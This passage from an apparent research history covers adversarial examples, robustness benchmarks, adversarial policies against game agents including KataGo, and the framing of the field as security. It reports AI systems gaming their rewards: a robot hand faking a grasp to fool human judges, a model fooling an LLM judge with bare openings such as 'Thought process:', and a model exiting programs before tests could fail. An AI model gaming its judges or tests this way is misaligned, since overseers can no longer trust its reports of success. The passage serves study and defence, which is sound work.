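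If the changes had been quirks of the first network, the second would have learned patterns that ordinary photographs do not contain, and it would have failed the test. Its success means the changes include patterns also found in real pictures of cats. When the team made the shifted set with a robust network instead, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Without the fragile patterns, it learned the shifted labels, as a person would have.

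### Transfer and two measures of distance

Networks trained on similar pictures should learn similar fragile patterns, so a change that exploits one network's patterns should often fool another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that scored highest on ordinary test pictures after this training. Five designs are a small sample, but the result suggests why different models share directions of attack, as Tramèr's team had found.

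The paper also analyses two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions along which the data vary little.

Suppose the two class means are at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first and is 98.7% accurate, but a change of length 0.125 can flip its classification of a typical input. The classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so by its measure this change is large. The attacker's limit is set in ordinary ℓ2 length, and by that measure the change is small. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" attributes adversarial vulnerability in this model to the mismatch between the two measures.

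Robust training replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix I:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here λ depends on the attacker's limit. When 1/λ is 0.1, the change needed in the example rises from 0.125 to about 0.77, and clean accuracy falls to about 86%.

### The Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had doubted the wrong-label experiment and then reproduced it themselves. No attempt at replication failed, and the argument was mostly about what the results meant.

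Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of robust features. When labels are random, visible features are initially unrelated to them, so even a slight change towards "cat" creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. With the random labels it scored 23.5%, a sizeable part of the 63.3% in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Goh compares it with 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result. With the shifted labels, the robust features strongly indicate the wrong class, so the classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, which makes the shifted set the stronger evidence.

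In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh also questioned the definition of these features. Adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas et al. replied that such sums cannot explain their experimental results, because an attack would flip only the useless part and a network trained on the altered images would link the robust part to the wrong label.

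Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain nothing useful. Ordinary PGD steps towards the target label t and may pick up real features of that class on the way. A dog altered to look like a plane, for instance, might become slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran's attack on a network f also used ten other networks fᵢ and moved the picture in the direction

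−( ∇ₓL(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y) )

which pushes f towards t while keeping the others at the correct label y. The last two columns of the table show what a new network learned from a shifted set made with each attack, with ε at 8 brightness levels.

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools another network | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
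| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

So bugs exist too, and an attacker with full access can find them near almost any picture. Even with PGD, the new network followed the visible objects more often than the hidden patterns. In Nakkiran's ℓ2 version, it followed the hidden patterns more often, scoring 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The preference for fragile features that Ilyas's team reported evidently depends on the attack.

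Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. Overfitting therefore caused the weakness, much as Tanay and Griffin would have predicted.

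Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone are responsible. This is a weaker claim than their original paper's title, although they had already acknowledged Nakkiran's examples in a footnote there. They still defended the claim that fixing bugs in models will not be enough. They added that, as their account of transfer predicts, Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, and training on them does not teach a model to classify real data.

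*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong and trained a new network on them with their wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Another network, trained only on pictures of clothes that an MNIST network had labelled as digits, classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, as in distillation.

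The authors agreed, but said that the features passed on must be useful, since copying useless ones would not help on the test set. Nakkiran's examples support this argument. They are also labeled with a trained network's answers, yet a network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that fragile features are one case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They wanted researchers to also study errors under noise and other ordinary disturbances. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand, and wrote that "the focus of our work is human-alignment".

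### Superposition and random networks

Later work has kept Nakkiran's distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seemed. It argues that if they were as good as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

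Another theory looks at how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. If feature j has strength aⱼ and direction vⱼ, the network's reading of it is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the second term stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading for "cat". Small changes add up in the same way in Goodfellow's linear explanation, but there the changes are to pixels instead of stored features.

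In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, but they hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis showed the reverse effect in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), where adversarial training reduced superposition in small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. In ImageNet networks, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could break the activity down into separate features, which it did better for robust networks. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so the causal evidence comes from small networks.

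In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between their features alone. The predicted directions closely matched those PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the data shape these arrangements, so the data affects transfer even if the weakness lies in how networks store features. The researchers regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as a complement to earlier explanations.

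*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) returns to a geometric explanation. It proves that in a convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step reverses the answer for a given input with at least 95% probability. For typical inputs, the step's ℓ2 length is a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. Since ‖x‖/√d is the typical size of one value, the length of the whole change is comparable to the brightness of a few pixels, however large the image. The proof requires smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and layers that do not widen much.

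A random network has not learned from any data, so these perturbations cannot be exploiting useful patterns. Networks may therefore be vulnerable before training, and ordinary training may do little to change that. But the theorem does not cover trained networks, and adversarial training can remove some of the vulnerability.

### If the network did what training asked

Researchers who saw adversarial examples as a flaw in learning had mostly looked for the flaw in the network or the training method. In the wrong-label experiment, the network learned patterns that predict the labels, which is all that training had rewarded. Shalizi had made a similar remark in 2014, but he meant the gaps between training pictures, which more pictures might fill. More pictures will not remove a pattern that really predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because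 some useful patterns are wrong only by people's idea of similarity. They conclude that designers will have to build human priorities into training explicitly.

For security, the distinction between bugs and features affects which attackers matter. An outsider who relies on transfer needs the shared patterns, whereas Nakkiran's bugs are useful mainly to someone who can compute attacks on the target itself. Nakkiran also pointed out a new threat that follows from the wrong-label experiment. Someone who imperceptibly altered every CIFAR-10 training picture but left the labels correct could make the resulting network give a predictable wrong answer 43.7% of the time. NeurIPS listed the paper by Ilyas and colleagues under "Privacy, Anonymity, and Security", although they described their focus as alignment with people.

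Some alignment researchers take adversarial examples as evidence that machine-learning systems do not, by default, learn what their designers want. They argue that adversarial training discourages particular features without fixing this underlying problem, and that it requires knowing in advance which changes should not affect the label. Others reply that an image classifier performs only raw perception, with different biases from human vision, and that classifiers' mistakes become more like people's as the models get larger.

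The experiments support a limited version of the alignment reading. They show a gap between what predicts the labels and what people meant by them. But a classifier has no goals, so the experiments are not evidence that a system would pursue the wrong goals. The gap matters more when the network provides the reward for training an agent. If some pattern predicts people's approval without being what they approve of, the network may learn to reward that pattern. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because the pattern would predict those ratings too.

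## Does resistance to small perturbations prevent other failures?

A camera can tilt or fog over without anyone attacking it. If research on small perturbations was also safety research, networks trained to resist these perturbations should make fewer mistakes when this happens. The same methods should also help when an agent or an opponent searches for mistakes without a limit like ε.

### Rotations and shifts

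In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested changes that a badly aimed camera might produce. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

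| Test pictures | Training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | PGD, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

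Training against small pixel changes barely helped on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST, mainly by making the network more vulnerable to shifted images. When the researchers allowed only shifts, worst-case accuracy on MNIST was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the PGD-trained one.

The third kind of training in the table worked much better. For each training picture, the researchers drew ten random rotations and shifts and trained the network on the one with the highest loss. This is the min-max objective of Mądry's team, with rotations and shifts as the permitted changes. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 52.8% without lowering clean accuracy.

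However, the usual gradient-based search for the worst change worked poorly for rotations and shifts. A 200-step gradient attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 62.7% accurate, while picking the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift cut its accuracy to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as a picture turns and shifts, and gradient steps get stuck on them.

### Fog, blur and noise

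Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test for ordinary damage to pictures. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. It measures average accuracy, and nobody chooses the corruption to suit the network. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet:

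corruption error = (network's errors, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's errors, summed likewise)

ResNet-50, a much newer network, made on average 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. But most of the improvement came from its better accuracy on clean pictures. ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when the pictures were corrupted, with a loss 105% as large.

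A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's answer changes across a sequence of nearly identical pictures. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that had already failed against stronger attacks, did help here. It cut the rate of changed answers by 41% on a smaller version of the test. A defence that gives little protection against an attacker can therefore still make a network steadier in ordinary use.

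Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offered a reason to expect such a link. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary and errs on a share μ of copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. The nearest error then lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ is 0.1 and a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, the predicted distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, away from the original, so the network should have an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than that. When Ford and colleagues measured real networks, the distances for most pictures were close to those predicted. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the error rate in noise, and don't require a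 peculiar decision boundary to explain them.

The paper also uses a theorem that applies to boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is at least μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within distance d of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the evidence for a link in clean pictures comes from the measurements. That link failed for the MNIST network built by Mądry's team, which resisted small perturbations but did worse than an ordinary network in noise. With a fifth of the pixels blacked out at random ("pepper" noise), its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

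On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did improve average accuracy on corrupted pictures. The table compares it with training on random noise.

| CIFAR-10 corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
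| Altered contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. Fog reduces the brightness differences between neighbouring parts of a picture, and a network trained to ignore small differences may be ignoring ones that matter, though Ford and colleagues did not establish the cause. Someone choosing a network for a car would need to know how often the car will drive in fog. They could also get the same average gain by training with random noise, which requires no search for the worst perturbation.

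Ford and colleagues also recommended corruption tests to people who build defences. Several defences that only hid their gradients did not make models more robust to noise, so a simple noise test, which needs no attack, would have cast doubt on them.

### Attacks that the designer did not expect

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (May 2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, tested whether training a network against one kind of attack protects it against others. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks, which covered five kinds at a range of sizes. One kind, the elastic attack, bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against large elastic attacks made networks more resistant to those attacks but less resistant to every other kind.

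*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which followed in August, turned this into a benchmark. Its score for a given attack is

UAR = 100 × (network's average accuracy under the attack) / (average accuracy of networks trained against that attack)

with both averages taken over several sizes of change. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as if its designer had known what was coming. In a later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), an undefended network averaged 14.0 over six attacks that included elastic changes and simulated fog and snow. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels raised the average to 42.3. With changes of up to 32 levels it was only 31.8, although the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks themselves kept rising. A researcher who ran only the standard test would have picked the wrong network.

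The best single method, training against ℓ2 changes, scored 50.7, so training against small perturbations also helped against quite different kinds of attack. But the network still scored only about half as well as one whose designer had foreseen the attack, and the training did not really help against fog. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than on attacks, raised a comparable network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images.

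OpenAI's 2019 research announcement, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, warned that testing against one kind of distortion can give a false sense of security. It used the term "attacks" throughout and ended by inviting readers interested in AI safety to apply for jobs.

### Opponents that win by falling over

Early attacks on game-playing agents used the same approach as attacks on classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), for instance, describes adversarial examples that interfered with agents playing four Atari games. But outside a laboratory, an attacker can rarely edit what an agent sees.

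In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore let the attacker act only by controlling a simulated body. In one of their games, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line while another humanoid blocks the way. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent for hundreds of millions of time steps. The researchers then stopped training the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

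The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Two checks support the explanation that the sight of the blocker caused the falls:

- When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. The same blindness made the runner worse against a normal blocker.
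- Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar sight was not enough. The position had to be one that training had found.

This resembles an adversarial example in every way except that it involves no small perturbation. As a defence, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the blocker. The blocker's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to handle normal opponents. Mixing normal games into the training limited that damage. The researchers then trained new blockers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them.

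### Six attempts to fix a Go program

The attack on KataGo used the same method, and its history since then is the longest test of adversarial training outside image classification. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first found an opponent that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely. The researchers ran the search again and found the cyclic attack, in which the opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

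The attacking program loses to amateurs. Yet one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the problem, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead.

KataGo's developer began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also trained their own defended program over nine rounds, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving. Each row of the table shows an attacker trained after the defence was in place.

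| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

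The nine-round program lost only a few percent of games against attackers it had already played. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with its own blind spots.

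Go should have been an easy case because the attacker can only make legal moves and robustness does not have to reduce accuracy. People can explain the cyclic attack to a beginner in a few minutes, and its new versions look much like the old one to a person. Adversarial training worked better on CIFAR-10 because PGD could search the small range of allowed changes to each picture fairly thoroughly. Nobody can search all the ways of playing Go, so the program learned to beat the attackers it had seen. The defences did make attacks harder, which is more useful against an opponent with limited resources than for guaranteeing that a failure will never happen.

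### When the agent exploits its judge

In Go, the search for mistakes came from outside the agent, whereas the safety argument was about an agent that finds mistakes in its own learned reward. Researchers saw agents do this as soon as they trained such rewards from human judgements.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a network to predict which clip they would prefer. They then trained the agent on those predictions. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the network, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. In another experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed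 to be grasping it. This fooled the human judges as well, so no improvement to the network would have helped.

The team addressed the first problem by repeatedly asking people about the agent's latest behaviour and retraining the reward network. This has the same structure as adversarial training, with the agent as the adversary, but it does not use ε or PGD.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the human and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against an imitation and watched the score from the original. That score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score went on rising. When they simply generated n answers and kept the one that the imitation liked best, the original's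 score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. Take invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β. The true score peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back where it began when d is 4, or the best of about 24 million. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the decline.

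This is good evidence that harder optimisation finds more of a judge's errors, but weaker evidence that those errors are adversarial examples. Choosing the highest of many slightly inaccurate scores favours overrated answers even if the judge has no strange blind spots.

Recent judges do have blind spots, though. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models often marked an answer as correct when it contained only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". They had noticed the problem when a model in training stopped solving its problems and wrote little except such openings. Adding cut-off answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data nearly eliminated the errors on the phrases they tested. The Go results are a reason to search for new blind spots in the repaired judge before trusting it.

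In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without a neural reward model, citing the risk of reward hacking. It used fixed rules to check final answers instead. This works only where a rule can be used to check the answer, and rules have gaps too. Two months later, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had passed programming tests by making the program exit before the tests could fail.

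None of these repairs used a network hardened against small perturbations. Such networks did modestly better on average on corrupted pictures and had some protection against unfamiliar attacks, but they did worse on foggy pictures and shifted digits. Researchers did reuse the procedure of training against the worst case that a search can find, then testing the result with a new search. It helped wherever they could describe the possible failures well enough to search them, as with rotations. They could not do this for Go openings and learned rewards, where the procedure has exposed failures more reliably than it has prevented them.

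## How security became the usual description

Researchers used the language of attack and defence to describe rotated photographs, stumbling robots and beaten Go programs, even when they were worried about a badly aimed camera or an agent's own mistakes. This suggests that security had become the usual description of adversarial examples, though how far it had still needs checking.

### Words and reasons

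By 2018 "attack", "defence", "adversary" and "threat model" were standard terms at machine-learning conferences as well as security ones. Why researchers adopted them is hard to establish. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers with a security motive to name at least one real system that their definition of an adversarial example would fit, and preferably to secure it. If a defence caused more errors on ordinary inputs, the researchers were also asked to explain why that system could tolerate them. Most papers probably did not do this already, since the advice would then have been unnecessary.

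The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* also argues that the newer literature's limits on what an attacker can change have led to misconceptions about what its results mean for security. Earlier work on spam might let an attacker rewrite every character of an e-mail, while the newer work might allow changes to only a few.

Where a paper appeared does not establish why it was written, either. Biggio's team presented their gradient attack, which they tested on malicious PDF files, at a European machine-learning conference. Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main security conferences.

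Some laboratories described adversarial examples as both a security and a safety problem, as OpenAI did in its 2017 post. In their report on Google Brain's contest, Kurakin and colleagues treated them as a security concern in the present and a safety problem in the long run. Brown and colleagues presented their bird-or-bicycle contest as a test of "safety and robustness".

So most of the vocabulary came from security. Nobody seems to have counted the papers by motive, so it is unknown whether most researchers were mainly concerned about real attackers.

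### From blind spots to threat models

Szegedy's team wrote about blind spots in 2013 and mentioned no attacker. In his 2015 post for KDnuggets, Goodfellow corrected eight myths about adversarial examples, and only three of his answers mention anyone trying to fool a model. He still studied them mainly because training on them made models more accurate. He ended the post by giving equal weight to avoiding "potential security problems" and to teaching algorithms a more accurate understanding of their tasks.

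The emphasis was different in *Breaking things is easy*, which Papernot and Goodfellow wrote in December 2016 to introduce a blog on the many ways to attack machine learning. They described their subject as "the security and privacy of machine learning". Goodfellow was then at OpenAI, and Papernot was a doctoral student at Penn State with a Google fellowship in security.

The 2015 and 2016 posts both begin by observing that a model's mistakes became surprising only once models worked well. The 2015 post then discusses how models behave on unusual inputs, while the 2016 post claims that most algorithms fail dramatically against "even a trivial adversary". Papernot and Goodfellow then sorted attacks by the properties that computer security traditionally protects. They used integrity and availability, as Barreno's team had ten years earlier, as well as confidentiality, which an attacker can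 breach, for example, by recovering patients' records from a model that diagnoses disease.

The panda that had illustrated the linear explanation in 2014 now illustrated an attack on integrity.

They defined a secure system very broadly, as any system that people can depend on to behave as expected. They described ordinary machine learning as having a very weak threat model, with no opponent. In this usage, protection against accidents is the easy case of security and needs no separate word.

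Two months later, OpenAI included an attacker in its definition of adversarial examples. Goodfellow recommended that definition in a keynote at a 2018 workshop on deep-learning security, though he acknowledged that the field had no standard one. He no longer required an adversarial example to be a small change to an existing picture. One of his examples was a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he had set up to confuse a model, and the model tagged it only as "material".

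In the same keynote, Goodfellow called the small-perturbation benchmark a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a current, applied security problem. He said real attacks would not stay within its perturbation limit, ε. He also gave reasons unrelated to attackers for studying adversarial examples. A related training method had come first in a recent comparison of ways to learn from partly labelled data, and the examples might help explain human perception.

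He thought the goals of security and ordinary machine learning had begun to separate, because security also depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat a model's mistakes. That would matter to someone worried about an agent searching for errors in the system that judges it, though it might not matter to someone who only counts accidents on ordinary inputs.

### What made the security terms spread

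The best-documented influence is an older field that already had concepts to use. *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, lists an annual workshop on AI and security that began in 2008. The 2011 paper "Adversarial Machine Learning" appeared there, and a 2013 meeting at Dagstuhl in Germany produced a manifesto on machine learning for computer security. Machine-learning conferences had done less, and by 2016 ICML, one of the largest, had held only one workshop on learning, security and privacy.

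The 2016 blog post is direct evidence that deep-learning researchers adopted the older field's terms. How the terms spread from there is less certain. Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers overlooked the security literature, and the 2018 survey makes the same point. I think people who worked in both fields, such as Papernot, brought the terms into deep learning, but this is an inference.

The word "adversarial" may also have helped, though it cannot explain much on its own. Goodfellow coined "adversarial examples" for a paper that involved no attacker, but security researchers already used the word for their own subject. Yet generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow introduced in 2014 and which train two networks against each other, did not become a security topic.

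Testing a classifier on new inputs requires knowing the right answers, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Goodfellow explained that the scoring rule avoids this by keeping the perturbation small, so that the altered picture can keep the original's label. He wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing what the picture showed, so that the test would cover more inputs, and he considered it a misconception that the changes were meant to be imperceptible. This gave researchers what he called the fruit fly of adversarial machine learning, a very hard problem that could be scored cheaply and automatically.

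This explains why so many papers used the same narrow test, but not why they described it as security, since the score does not require a real attacker. They probably did so because the test's rules described an imaginary attacker. An author could write about attacks and defences, and report a number that reviewers could compare with earlier ones, without asking who would carry out the attack.

The cleverhans software library may have made this easier still, though its effect on how people described their work is a guess. Papernot and Goodfellow described it as a tool for benchmarking how vulnerable models are to adversarial examples. Although it was named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned the wrong thing, the library was a collection of attacks. In 2018 Goodfellow told his audience that testing with it would show whether a model was robust to the best known attacks.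 The following year, he and Papernot co-wrote guidelines warning that testing with existing attacks at their default settings was not enough.

Contests and workshops rewarded the same format. Kurakin and colleagues argued that a contest between independent teams simulated real-life security much better than a designer's test of their own defence. That was a reason to use opponents to evaluate defences, and the format then divided entrants into attackers and defenders, whatever their interests.

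Some authors may have exaggerated the threat to get published. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, an organiser of the bird-or-bicycle contest, wrote that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real threat, but that journalists and policymakers often miss it. A commenter on the piece wondered whether researchers privately saw their work as a research problem but presented it as a real-world one because they thought their papers wouldn't be accepted otherwise. The commenter offered no evidence for this, and it would be difficult to test.

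### Who paid, and for what

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), the largest programme for which this report gives figures. GARD, run by the US military's research agency, aimed to develop a theory of defensible machine learning, build defences for a range of settings, and create a testbed for measuring them against particular threats. It came too late to have started the change to a security vocabulary, which was by then more than two years old.

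DARPA's GARD programme may have reinforced this security vocabulary. In its programme description, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" about finding effective defences, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes an award to a University of Maryland team, which listed copyright filters and detectors of terrorist material and fake news among its examples of vulnerable systems.

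Even so, DARPA called the problem an "acute safety challenge", and its main example was a self-driving car that accelerates past an altered stop sign. DARPA (2021) used the word "safety" again when it released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools to the public. GARD was a military programme against deliberate deception, but DARPA evidently saw no conflict between the security and safety labels.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, supported similar work explicitly for safety reasons. It recommended $100,000 for what it called machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr at Stanford. It valued the research for testing how learned models perform in the worst case, and expected good security research to be very important for AI safety.

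Open Philanthropy also recommended $330,000 over three years for David Wagner, Carlini's co-author on several attacks, to study adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It gave the same purpose for a $330,792 grant for Dimitris Tsipras. The three grants add up to about a quarter of the Maryland award. They show that a safety funder could pay for work described as security, but not that funding led anyone to describe it that way.

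### A gap on the safety side

Security terms may also have spread because few people offered an alternative. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined its subject as accidents and listed security separately, so an author who accepted that division would naturally put a paper about attackers under security. But no document shows that authors chose security terms for this reason, and "Concrete Problems" itself cited adversarial examples as a warning about learned rewards.

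*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that safety researchers had often assumed robustness would improve naturally as systems became more capable, and that those focused on existential risk had given the subject comparatively little attention. FAR.AI did not measure this, and there were exceptions, including Christiano's work on adversarial training. If the account is right, it helps explain why the arguments about learned judges and rare catastrophes influenced the field's language less than the threat model did.

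### Three reasons for the same test

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences. The nine authors included Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry, so the paper is good evidence of how leading researchers then explained their work. They gave three common reasons for studying defences:

1. **To stop an attacker.** Someone might want to get an indecent picture past a filter, malware past a detector or an advertisement past an ad blocker. The authors also mention altered road signs, but note that few real attackers would have a financial reason to harm self-driving cars.
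2. **To estimate the worst case.** If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A determined search may find the failure much sooner.
3. **To measure progress towards human abilities.** Machines can match people on ordinary pictures and still do no better than guessing on altered ones that people read easily.

Only one of these reasons requires an attacker outside the laboratory. In the others, the adversary is a way to measure how badly a system can fail or how much its vision differs from a person's.

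The authors still wanted every paper to state a threat model. Without stated limits on what an adversary can change, a claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an unlimited adversary could replace the picture or alter the network's weights. The authors also wanted papers to test defenses with adaptive attacks, whatever the motive for the research.

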